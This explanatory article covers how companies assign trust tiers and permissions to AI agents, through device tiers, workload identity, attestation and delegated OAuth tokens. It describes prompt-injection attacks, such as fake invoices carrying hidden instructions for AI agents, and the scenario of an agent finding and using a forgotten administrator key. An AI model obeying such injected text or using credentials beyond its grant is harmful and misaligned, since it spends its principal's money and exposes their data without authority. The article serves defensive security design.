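# How software agents are given levels of trust, and how those levels should change

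## What a trust tier is and where the idea came from

A trust tier is a named level of privilege in a computer system. Each resource, such as a document store, database or payment service, has a minimum tier, and a person, device or program below that tier cannot reach it. Large companies worked out such tiers for their employees' laptops and phones. They now face a similar decision about software agents, which are programs that choose and take actions for someone. An AI agent is a software agent that runs on a language model. Such agents can read mailboxes, change records and spend money, so companies have to decide how much each one may do and what evidence would justify letting it do more or less.

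### A purchasing agent and its permissions

A manufacturer might use an AI agent in its purchasing department to read emails from suppliers, draft orders and pay invoices. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. On a server, the agent is also a workload, meaning a running piece of software, such as a process or container, that needs its own identity. If the manufacturer runs ten copies of the agent on ten servers, there are ten workloads but still one principal.

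When the agent asks the payment system to send $4,000 to a supplier, the system must make two checks. Authentication establishes whether the request came from the purchasing agent or from another program using its password. Authorisation determines what the requester is allowed to do, in this case whether the purchasing agent may pay this sum to this supplier. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that permissions do not carry over from one step of a job to the next. For example, an agent with permission to read a contract may have no permission to send it to anyone.

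Security engineers try to follow the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that only drafts orders should not have access to the payment system. The rule limits the damage when something goes wrong. With an AI agent, the most likely problem is prompt injection, in which text placed in the agent's input makes it follow an outsider's instructions.

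David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text as one stream, and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar flaw, which let attackers slip commands into web forms, but engineers can fix it because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully cure prompt injection. In the indirect form of the attack, an outsider writes something that the system will later read, such as a supplier's email, without ever touching the system itself.

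*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Fake invoices for around $88,000 carried hidden instructions for any AI agent that read the email.

Models have become much harder to fool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.77% succeeded when the instructions were in outside content that an agent was processing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but that attackers given 15 attempts in a more general test succeeded 2% of the time. After an email assistant kept its secret through 6,000 attempts, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still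 thought a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, and he advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. Paying an invoice is nearly irreversible, and a stranger can send the purchasing agent as many emails as he likes.

David C passes on a rule for this situation from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the purchasing agent's power to pay whenever it opened a supplier's email. That would be safe, but it would also remove most of the reason for having the agent.

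### How Google built tiers for devices

Google turned trust tiers into a working system with BeyondCorp, a project to rebuild how its employees reach internal applications. It began the project after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to the project's website, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Until then, like nearly everyone, Google had relied on a firewall around a private network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), the first paper on the project, compares that design to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can move freely inside. It proposes treating the internal network as no safer than the public internet and checking every request separately.

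In the worked example, an engineer opens Google's code-review tool. The laptop presents a certificate, which identifies the device. The engineer enters a login and a second factor into a sign-on service, which issues a short-lived token that identifies the person. This completes authentication. The Access Control Engine then authorises every request separately. It checks that the person belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a company device in good standing, and that both have a high enough level of trust. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

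The laptop's level of trust comes from machinery that Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, a follow-up with the same main title, set out in detail. It starts with the Device Inventory Service, which collected data on every known device from more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Some of these data are observations, such as the operating system's version or the result of the last security scan. IT staff enter the rest by hand, for instance the name of the laptop's owner. A second program, the Trust Inferer, reads dozens of fields in the inventory and sets the highest tier that the device may reach. Each resource has its own minimum tier. If T(d) is the tier of device d, and M(r) is the minimum for resource r, then d can reach r only if

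T(d) ≥ M(r)

and the user also passes whatever other checks the access policy contains. Osborn and colleagues illustrate the idea with a catering company, whose delivery crew needs the address of a wedding and can do without the billing system. A single service can also have several minimums. Google could set one tier for reading from it and another for writing to it, as Janosko and La Prairie (2017), in *Mobility best practice in connected workspaces*, explain.

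Google started with four tiers: untrusted, basic access, privileged access and highly privileged access. According to SecurityWeek's *This is How Google Secures Devices for Its 61,000 Employees*, four was a compromise, because more tiers would have made the system too complex and fewer would have brought back all-or-nothing access. Employees picked the tier for their own device, accepting more restrictions on it in return for more data, but in practice they could not work out which tier they needed. Google (2019) admits in a retrospective that the extra middle tier caused intense confusion for little benefit. By then, most devices were in the untrusted, basic access or highly privileged access tiers. An untrusted device could reach only public data. Basic access required an approved version of the operating system, and the top tier added further rules, such as disk encryption and the latest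 security patches.

Google made all of this possible by using certificates only to prove a device's identity. A separate system decided how much to trust the device, and could update that decision as often as the company wished. In older systems, the certificate also served as proof of trust. If a company renewed certificates once a year, a new security requirement could take a year to reach every device. The only way to penalize a device that broke the rules was to cancel its certificate, which cut off all its access.

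### How a device's tier changed

A laptop that had been off the network for a while and lacked some minor patches dropped to an intermediate tier, where it could use some business applications but not others. If it lacked a critical patch or its antivirus software reported an infection, it might be able to reach only the services that would repair it. A stolen laptop could lose all access. The Trust Inferer re-evaluated a device when its state changed or when it stopped sending updates.

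Osborn and colleagues write that Google made credentials expire sooner on devices it trusted more. A highly trusted device can reach more sensitive data, so Google checked more often that the right user was present. These checks interrupted users more often at higher tiers, which gave anyone who did not need the top tier a reason to stay out of it. Devices in a high tier also had less time to install updates, a few business days in the paper's example.

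If someone copied one laptop's certificate to another machine, the system detected that two devices held the same certificate but that their other identifiers did not match, and it lowered the tier.

These changes usually took effect in under a second, though some data sources needed several minutes. This speed was risky because a mistake in a rule could strip access from thousands of healthy machines. Google therefore used dashboards covering 30 days to track each rule's likely effect before enforcing it. It also allowed grace periods in which a device could break a rule and keep its tier.

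All of these rules concern the device's present state, so a laptop doesn't move up a tier by going years without an incident. A laptop with no past incidents but a missing critical patch ranks below a week-old one that has the patch, and it regains its tier once someone installs the update. Google did keep historical data on devices, but for audits, investigations and studying trends. It came closer to using a track record when it migrated devices to the new system, where a month of running successfully under the new network's restrictions was a strong signal that a device could move there. But that month showed only that the move wouldn't disrupt the employee's work, and the new network gave the device fewer privileges.

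Users' behaviour played a small part in how much they were trusted. Ward and Beyer mention that a user who logged in from a new location might get a different level of trust, and SecurityWeek reported that in 2017 Google was still only considering whether to compare users' conduct with their normal activity. Relying so little on behaviour was reasonable for laptops, because a laptop does roughly what its user tells it to do. The chief danger is that somebody else has taken control of it, and missing patches and mismatched certificates are good evidence of that danger.

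### Why AI agents strain the model

Suppose the manufacturer applies the same rules to its purchasing agent. The server is patched and its disk is encrypted, the certificate is valid, and the software is an approved version, so the agent gets the top tier. If the agent then obeys a malicious email, every field in the inventory stays the same.

*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), a paper from the network company Cloudflare, observes that BeyondCorp assumed a human at a device, acting at human speed. Google, which designed BeyondCorp, has reached the same view. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) says that AI is changing the assumptions behind company security, and *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) adds that the application is no longer the right boundary for trust.

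Besides untrusted text, another source of strain is that a user states a goal and the agent chooses the steps as it learns more. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from company records, which it can process locally or send to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party, so finishing the job does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. Least privilege is also harder to apply, because the permissions a task needs depend on a plan that does not yet exist when the company grants them.

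An agent can also run as many copies at once. Two laptops with the same certificate pointed to theft or a mistake, but a company may start fifty legitimate copies of its purchasing agent on a busy morning and shut them all down by noon. Credentials that last for months are a poor fit for agents that run for a few hours. Silverlock warns that such credentials outlive the work and linger in logs and memory, where an attacker can reuse them. Copies also raise questions that devices never did, such as whether all fifty should share one tier and whether a fault in one should count against the rest.

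Agents also hand work to other agents. The purchasing agent might ask a second agent to compare prices. That agent calls a tool, which queries a supplier's system. Silverlock notes that somewhere along this chain, it can become unclear whom the work is for. A helper may also keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan.

Google's proposed successor to BeyondCorp controls access to each action on each resource, rather than to the application as a whole, and considers behaviour and the content of the data as well as identity and device. Valente and Zalewski illustrate it with an invented sales agent that tries to open a confidential strategy document. The agent and the person who prompted it both hold valid certificates, so BeyondCorp lets them in. The new system compares the document with that person's work assignment, finds no match, and has the person confirm the request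 and then get approval from the team that owns the data. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report that early prototypes have improved the detection of abuse, but they give no figures. Silverlock would rather reduce what the agent can do, which leaves less to judge, though he thinks the two approaches work together.

Google's new model uses behaviour mainly as a reason for suspicion, for example when someone opens far more files than their colleagues do. But Valente and Zalewski also imagine letting users skip some security checks when they show up at their usual time and place. Regular behaviour would then earn a small privilege, something BeyondCorp's rules for devices never allowed.

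### Five answers

There are several ways to decide whether the manufacturer should let the agent pay invoices unsupervised. The one closest to BeyondCorp judges the agent by what it is and where it runs, and allows payments only from a workload whose code and machine the company can verify. Another looks at who delegated the job, so the agent's payment limit is never higher than the purchasing manager's and is often lower. Designers of capability tokens check only whether the agent holds an unforgeable credential for this particular payment. They do this to protect against the confused deputy, a program with valid authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. Supporters of earned autonomy would start the agent on small invoices and raise its limit as its track record grows. Their opponents would never promote it for past behaviour, because even a long record of honest payments doesn't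 guarantee that the next one will be honest.

The disagreement is about how much a clean record can prove, whether the agent that earned it is still the same agent a month later, whether somebody can fake a reputation, how trust should rise, and how quickly a company should be able to take it away.

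## Privilege from what the software is and where it runs

The quickest way to connect the manufacturer's purchasing agent to the payment system is to paste a secret key into the agent's configuration file. The payment system then accepts any request that carries the key, whether it comes from the agent, a contractor who copied the file, or malware that found the key in a log. Anyone who holds the key therefore gets the $5,000 limit the company intended for the agent.

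*AI Identity*, a survey by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% treat an agent as a party with its own identity. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo object that a shared key doesn't prove identity. They add that it gives broad access to a service regardless of what the task needs, and that people often leave it unprotected in configuration files and logs. They want every agent to have its own identifier, permissions and credentials, with the credentials lasting only as long as the agent does.

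### The case for starting with identity

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. The coalition is an industry group, and people from Google, Amazon, IBM and Intel contributed to the document. In one of its examples of failure, an invoice agent obeys a malicious prompt, alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments, all under a shared account, so the company can't easily tell who or what acted. In another, an attacker replaces the approved model, and the agent keeps running with the same credentials.

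To counter this, the coalition proposes tying a high-risk agent's identity to its exact code and model. The agent's builder signs a manifest that records the version, the signer and a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. When the agent runs, a separate program checks that the loaded software matches the manifest. If it doesn't, the agent immediately loses the ability to take high-impact actions.

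This kind of evidence is useful because a machine can check it exactly. A hash either matches or it doesn't, and a persuasive email can't change the result. The other ways of granting privilege mostly depend on this evidence too. A purchasing manager can't delegate a job to an agent without a way to identify it, and a track record is useless if the company can't tell whether today's agent is the one that earned it.

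### How SPIRE issues an identity

Keeping every password in a secure vault doesn't solve the problem of the pasted key, because the agent then needs a password to open the vault, and someone has to store that password somewhere. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for giving identities to workloads, was designed to remove this initial secret. SPIRE is its reference implementation.

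SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI. An administrator first registers the purchasing agent with the server. The entry contains the purchasing agent's name, which is made up of the company's domain and a path such as "purchasing-agent". It also lists the machines on which the purchasing agent may run and the properties a process must have to receive the name.

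SPIRE first verifies the machine's identity. When a new machine starts up, its helper has no password, so on a rented cloud machine it can fetch a document, signed by the cloud provider, that identifies the machine and the account renting it. The SPIRE server checks the signature with the provider's public key and issues the helper a short-lived credential. On hardware the company owns, a security chip can supply the evidence instead.

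SPIRE then attests the process. The purchasing agent connects to the helper over a channel that exists only inside the machine, and presents no credentials. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is on the other end of the channel and collects its properties. These can include the user account it runs under and the hash of its container image, the package from which the process started. If R(i) is the set of properties registered for identity i, and O(p) is the set that the helper observes for process p, then p can receive i only if

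R(i) ⊆ O(p)

The process must have every registered property. Otsuka and colleagues explain that this prevents a rogue program on the same machine from getting the purchasing agent's identity just by requesting it. But the protection depends on which properties the administrator registers. If an entry lists only a user account, every program running under that account can get the identity.

If the properties match, the helper creates a private key, and the server signs a certificate for the corresponding public key. The certificate is called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), though an SVID can also be a signed token. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper automatically replaces it about halfway through. When the agent calls the payment system, each side presents its SVID and proves that it holds the matching private key. The key never crosses the network, so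 an eavesdropper can't intercept and reuse it.

Nobody gives the agent a password. The process instead relies on the cloud provider's record of which machines it has rented out and the operating system's record of which processes it is running. Some secrets remain, such as the signing keys of the provider and the SPIRE server, but they are kept in a few guarded places rather than in every configuration file. For machines with no better evidence of their identity, SPIRE offers a joining token, which is an initial secret but works only once.

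Ten copies of the purchasing agent on ten servers match the same entry, so they receive the same name but different keys. A company that bases tiers on this name will give all ten the same tier. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each running copy its own identity, so that an investigator can tell which one made a payment.

Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production together with related standards, and they rate it the most mature option for authenticating agents. Its main drawback is that it concentrates trust. An intruder who controls the SPIRE server can issue any identity, and one with full control of a machine can obtain the identities registered for that machine. A commenter from the company Hushmesh raised a broader concern under NIST's August post, that anyone who accepts an agent's identity also has to trust the infrastructure,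 operators and key management of the organisation that issued it. This is tolerable within one manufacturer, which already trusts its own IT department, but harder to accept between a manufacturer and a supplier it has never met.

### Where the software came from

SPIRE can confirm that a container has the registered hash, but someone must first decide whether the software with that hash is safe to register. To decide, they need provenance, which is evidence of who built the software, from what source and by what process.

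A framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this evidence. Level 0 means there is none. At build level 1, the builder supplies a record of how it made the package, which helps catch mistakes but is easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service, rather than a developer's laptop, to produce and sign the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, so someone who can edit a project's build script can't forge the record of what the script did.

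Before installing a new version of the purchasing agent, the manufacturer can check that the package's hash matches the one in the record, that the signature is valid, and that the source code and build service are the ones it expects. With Sigstore, an open project for signing software, builders don't have to guard a long-term key. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and identifies the person or automated workflow doing the signing, and it adds the signature to a public log.

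Builders can sign a model in the same way, by hashing the files that hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A signature is much firmer evidence than a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training data and test results. Otsuka and colleagues note that a card offers no cryptographic guarantee that it describes the model in use. But a signed model helps only a company that runs the model itself. If the purchasing agent calls a model on a vendor's servers, the manufacturer has no weights to hash and must trust the vendor to report which version answered.

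Provenance can also be accurate about malicious software. In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, and inserted a cryptocurrency miner into two releases. The project's real workflow built and published them, so they carried valid attestations. Those attestations helped investigators work out how the attack had happened, but a customer who checked only for a valid signature from the right project would have installed the miner. Level 3 might not have helped either, because it protects the accuracy of the build record but doesn't check whether what goes into the build is safe. Provenance still limits attackers, who have to compromise the real source or build process instead of just uploading a lookalike package, and who leave a trail when they do.

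### What hardware attestation proves

Both the signed package and SPIRE's check of the process rely on the machine's operating system to report accurately. An intruder who controls the operating system can make it report any hash. With hardware attestation, the evidence comes from the processor instead. Recent server chips from Intel and AMD can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the rest of the machine can't read.

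In the procedure that the Coalition for Secure AI describes, the agent's code starts inside the protected area, which generates a key pair. The processor then produces a signed report, known as a quote, that ties the public key to a measurement of the protected area. An attestation service checks the quote and issues an SVID or another short-lived token. The payment system checks both the token and the attestation behind it before granting access.

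The measurement is mainly a hash of the code and data the protected area started with. The quote also covers details such as the firmware version and whether debugging is on. The processor signs the quote with a key that traces back to a certificate from its manufacturer. A careful verifier checks that chain, compares the measurement with the approved value, rejects outdated firmware and makes sure the quote isn't a replay of an old one. An intruder with full control of the operating system still can't move the agent's private key to another program, because the key never leaves the protected area.

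In October 2025, academics published two physical attacks that weakened this assurance. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a $50 device that sits between the processor and its memory and defeats the protections of both Intel's and AMD's chips on an older type of memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue then published TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory and costs under $1,000. These chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone who watches the memory traffic can gradually work out secrets. The TEE.fail researchers used this to extract the keys a machine uses to sign its quotes, and then forged quotes that passed verification.

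Intel and AMD responded that these designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. That is a fair answer for a manufacturer that rents servers in a guarded data centre, where a stranger can't easily open the case, but a weaker one for a company that relies on quotes from strangers. An attacker who extracts a key from his own machine can use it to vouch for software that runs with no protection, without touching the victim's server. A verifier can reduce the danger by accepting quotes only from processors it knows to be in a trusted data centre, but it must then trust the data centre's operator again, which some customers bought the hardware to avoid.

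### Turning evidence into a tier

Google's device tiers depended on separating identity from the decision about access, and the Coalition for Secure AI separates them for agents too. It classifies an agent by its capability and the harm its access could do, then requires correspondingly strong evidence. A bot that answers common questions needs only a narrow account. An agent that can read sensitive data but can't change it needs attestation of its environment and a credential for each task. An agent that handles money needs the full set of controls, including continuous checks and human approval of important actions. The controls on an agent increase if its access grows.

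The coalition's own worked example is an invoice agent much like the manufacturer's. In its sample policy, the agent can make a payment only when all of these hold:

- the agent has the role of invoice agent, and the user it works for is an accounts-payable analyst;
- the amount is no more than 5,000;
- the supplier is on the approved list;
- the current risk score is below 70.

Identity settles only the first of these conditions. The coalition also wants the decision to take behaviour into account, so that the company can, for example, switch off automatic payments after a burst of payments to a new supplier. Even the strongest supporters of identity therefore require it before considering the other conditions, but don't think it justifies a high tier on its own.

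Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much protection such checks add in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. They simulated organisations whose agents send one another requests, and ran 14 kinds of attack against agents built on five models, with five variations of each attack and three repetitions of each variation. A panel of other models judged the outcomes. Without any of the checks, the agents contained 43% of attacks, mostly because the model happened to refuse. With every check on, they contained 84%, and the checks added about 174 microseconds to each request.

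| Attack | Stopped before the relevant check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request from an outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | 56% | 100% |
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% |
| Approved tool replaced with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |
| Agent's standing instructions edited | 27% | 100% |

The result in the right-hand column is expected, since a program that compares two hashes will detect when they differ. The middle column is more informative. Without attestation, nothing detected a swapped model, because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. This is good evidence that a certificate alone is not enough to justify a high tier. The experiment provides little evidence of how well attestation holds up against a determined intruder, because everything ran in a single simulated process, with no signed hardware reports.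 The system also checked an agent's setup only when a request first arrived, so it did not check agents that handled the request later.

### The cloud providers and NIST

A company no longer has to build all of this itself. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents in the same directory as employees, where an administrator can restrict or disable them. Amazon's AgentCore Identity gives each agent a workload identity and stores its credentials for outside services in a vault. Google Cloud adopted SPIFFE names for agents on its managed platform and ties their access tokens to a certificate, so a stolen token won't work elsewhere. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the chipmaker's Open Agent Safety Platform combines controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring.

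These services make a well-identified agent almost as easy to set up as one with a pasted key, which probably matters more for security than any refinement of the standards. However, Otsuka and colleagues found that agent identity products use incompatible credential formats and different roots of trust, so an identity trusted within one company's systems may not be recognized outside them.

NIST has spent 2026 trying to establish some common practice. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on AI agents, with SPIFFE and SPIRE among the candidates. Much of the paper is a list of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to apply least privilege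 when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

The August post, which drew on those comments, warned against overly broad access and reliance on human approval, besides shared and long-lived keys. People who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October with principles for building such systems. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said federal agencies still have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

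Sources disagree about how much new identity infrastructure agents need. NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI want to extend companies' existing identity systems. Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers must start from first principles, because infrastructure designed for humans can't be adapted to agents, which anyone can copy and which may behave differently on the same input. NIST and the coalition have the stronger argument for authenticating a running program, because SPIFFE wasn't designed for humans. The objection carries more weight when authority passes through several agents, where Otsuka and colleagues found no standard ready for production.

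### Recognising agents from outside

Booth and colleagues limited NIST's project to agents inside an enterprise and left out those that arrive from untrusted sources. But the manufacturer's suppliers can't ignore agents from outside. When the purchasing agent visits a supplier's website to check a price, the supplier has no SPIRE server with a record of that agent. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the name in their requests, which anyone can fake, or by their network address, which many unrelated programs may share.

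Engineers at Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has taken it up. It lets a website identify an agent by a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a standard location on its own web domain. The agent uses the matching private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so the signature works only on that site and only for a short time. The request also points to the published key, which the website fetches to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

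A valid signature shows who operates an agent, but not which model it runs, who it is acting for or whether its intentions are good. A supplier can still use the signature to let in agents from operators it recognises, slow down the rest and complain to the operator when an agent misbehaves. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a cautious default for outside agents even when their credentials are valid, for example letting them read but not change anything.

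Nguyen and Husain propose a stronger arrangement, in which the receiving organisation also checks the caller's model, tools and standing instructions against a list that the caller's own organisation has approved. The supplier would then notice if someone had tampered with the purchasing agent on its way to the website, but would still have to trust the manufacturer's judgement about what to approve.

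### What a valid identity leaves open

The purchasing agent can pass every check described so far and still do something disastrous. Otsuka and colleagues describe the problem as authenticating the container but not the content. An agent with a valid SVID can read a malicious email a second later and start working for the person who wrote it. Nguyen and Husain say their attestation doesn't defend against instructions hidden in data. It hashes the agent's standing instructions, which the company wrote and can approve in advance, but nobody can approve the hash of a supplier's email before it is sent.

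Supporters of identity can reply that they never meant it to work alone. The coalition's sample policy would reject a fake $88,000 invoice like those in the October fraud campaign because it exceeds the payment limit, even if the invoice had completely fooled the agent. The limit has to be tied to a reliable identity, or the attacker could find a program without one. This reply is convincing for large, crude frauds, but much less so for an attacker who breaks into an approved supplier's mailbox and asks for $4,900, since that request would meet every condition unless the risk score flagged it.

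Agents on employees' own computers present a more basic difficulty. If a buyer installs the purchasing agent on her laptop and runs it under her own account, the operating system reports the same user for the agent, her browser and her spreadsheet. An administrator could also register the hash of the program file, but many agents run inside a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, whose hash is the same for every script. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and reach everything she can, and that the company may later be unable to show which of them acted. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, or in a hardened harness, the software that surrounds the model and limits its actions. A container lets the operating system distinguish the agent from the user's other programs. But they accept that local agents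 will persist because many developers prefer them.

Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that an agent pursuing a goal may find a forgotten credential and use it. If the purchasing agent uses an administrator's old key that it finds in a shared folder, the payment system will treat the agent as an administrator, regardless of its attested identity. So a company gets the full benefit of SPIFFE only after it has found the old keys and stopped its important systems from accepting them, which may be most of the work of adopting SPIFFE at a large firm.

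Several readers of the August post thought it left out a step. One of them, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies, titled his response "Identity Is Not Authority" and asked how a system that has identified an agent should establish that the agent has authority for a particular action. An SVID can show the payment system that a request to send $4,000 comes from the genuine purchasing agent, but not that anyone in the purchasing department asked for the payment.

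## Privilege passed down from a person through a delegation chain

To close this gap, the payment system can require proof that a person authorised the agent to pay. Suppose the manufacturer's finance manager gave the purchasing agent permission to pay supplier invoices. If the payment system can verify this, the company knows whose authority the agent is using and whom to question about a bad payment. On this view, the agent can do only what a person had permission to do and chose to delegate, and that person remains accountable for the result.

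Tracing an agent's privilege back to a person gives a company someone to hold accountable when something goes wrong. The company can question, retrain or dismiss a finance manager, but it can't do any of this to a process that has stopped running. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent has no legal personhood, so its authority has to come from a person or organisation. This approach also saves companies from inventing new rules. Most have already decided how much a finance manager may spend and who audits her, and an agent that acts under her authority is subject to the same limits.

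South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions its actions require. They also want an agent's credential to describe the agent's limitations. In their invented example, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. It can't process a specialist's video assessment, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the credential had described the agent's limitations, the portal could have sent the video to a human.

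### Impersonation and delegation

The finance manager could give the agent her password, which would let it impersonate her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) defines impersonation as acting in such a way that the service can't distinguish the agent from the person. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential names both parties. If the agent makes a $4,000 payment by impersonation, the log shows that the finance manager paid, whereas under delegation it shows that the purchasing agent paid on her behalf.

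Some companies share logins with agents, even for sensitive work. Members of the OpenID Foundation, a standards group, described several cases to NIST in *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Private equity firms had assistants that read email and documents under partners' logins while investigating possible acquisitions. Insurers had agents that decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. As with any shared account, investigators can't tell who acted. The group adds that sharing logins also makes tools for detecting stolen accounts less effective, because the tools are designed for logins that each belong to one person with fairly steady habits.

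Jones and colleagues allow impersonation tokens to be limited to a short time, a narrow purpose or a single use. Such a token can limit the damage as well as a delegated token can, but the service still can't identify the agent or record it in its logs.

### The fields of a token exchange

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your calendar. An authorisation server shows you the screen and, if you approve, gives the app an access token to present to the calendar service. Token exchange extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another.

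Suppose the purchasing agent wants a second agent, the bank checker, to confirm a supplier's account number. It sends the authorisation server a request with these fields:

| Field | Status | Content in this example |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | required | a fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| subject_token | required | the token the agent holds on the finance manager's behalf |
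| subject_token_type | required | the kind of token this is |
| actor_token | optional | a credential that identifies the purchasing agent |
| actor_token_type | required with an actor token | the kind of credential this is |
| audience or resource | optional | the bank checker, by name or by web address |
| scope | optional | permission to read bank details |
| requested_token_type | optional | the kind of token the agent wants back |

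The server's reply contains the new token (access_token), its kind (issued_token_type) and how to use it (token_type). A token_type of "Bearer" means that anyone who holds the token can use it. The reply should also give the token's lifetime in seconds (expires_in), and it must list the permissions (scope) if they differ from what the agent requested. It can include a refresh token, which the agent can later use to get new access tokens, but servers usually leave it out.

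The distinction between impersonation and delegation depends on an optional field, the actor token. If the agent doesn't send one, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which does not name the agent. Even when the agent sends one, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both the person and the agent. The standard also lets a server skip authenticating the program that makes the request, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for other tokens.

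Inside the new token, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the person, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the party acting for her. When authority passes through several agents, the server nests one "act" inside another, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost. Another field, "may_act", can identify a party allowed to become the actor. If "may_act" in the finance manager's token lists only the purchasing agent, the server can refuse a request from any other program.

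### Three tokens for one bank check

The finance manager approves the purchasing agent's access one morning. Later that day, a supplier emails to say it has changed banks. Before paying, the purchasing agent asks the bank checker to compare the new account with the company's supplier register. By the time the check is complete, the authorisation server has issued three tokens.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
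|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | purchasing agent | purchasing agent | bank checker |
| Who receives and verifies it | company finance systems | bank checker | supplier register |
| Person (sub) | finance manager | finance manager | finance manager |
| Current actor | purchasing agent, in client_id | purchasing agent, in act | bank checker, in act |
| Earlier actor | none | none | purchasing agent, in the nested act |
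| Permissions | pay invoices, read bank details | read bank details | read bank details |
| Lifetime | one hour | five minutes | one minute |

Each recipient uses the authorisation server's public key to check the server's signature on the token. It also checks that the token is addressed to it, has not expired and covers the request. If the token is in a format that only the server can read, the recipient queries the server about it instead.

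The signature proves that the server issued the token, but neither the finance manager nor the purchasing agent has signed anything in it. The supplier register therefore has to trust that the server recorded the chain correctly. Under the standard, the register must also base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. So if the company discovers that someone has hijacked the purchasing agent, it has to stop the authorisation server from issuing tokens like the third one, because the register isn't supposed to reject them for naming the agent in a nested field.

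The third token can't pay anyone. If a malicious attachment fools the bank checker, the worst the checker can do directly is read bank details. But it can report that a fraudulent account is genuine, and the purchasing agent, which can pay, may act on that report. Narrower permissions at each hop limit an agent's own actions but not the effect of what it reports to the agent above it.

### Why permission should be the overlap

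Suppose the finance manager may approve payments up to $50,000, a junior buyer up to $1,000, and the purchasing agent itself up to $5,000. If the payment system checked only the agent's limit, the buyer could use the agent as a confused deputy to pay a $4,000 invoice that she may not approve herself. If the system checked only the person's limit, anyone who hijacked the agent while it worked for the finance manager could take $50,000.

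The payment system avoids both problems by allowing only what the person and the agent may each do. If P is the set of actions the person may take, A is the set the agent may take, and G is what the person granted for this task, the effective permission is

E = P ∩ A ∩ G

The limit is therefore $5,000 for the finance manager and $1,000 for the buyer. Each further agent in the chain adds another set of permissions to the overlap, so authority can only shrink or stay the same.

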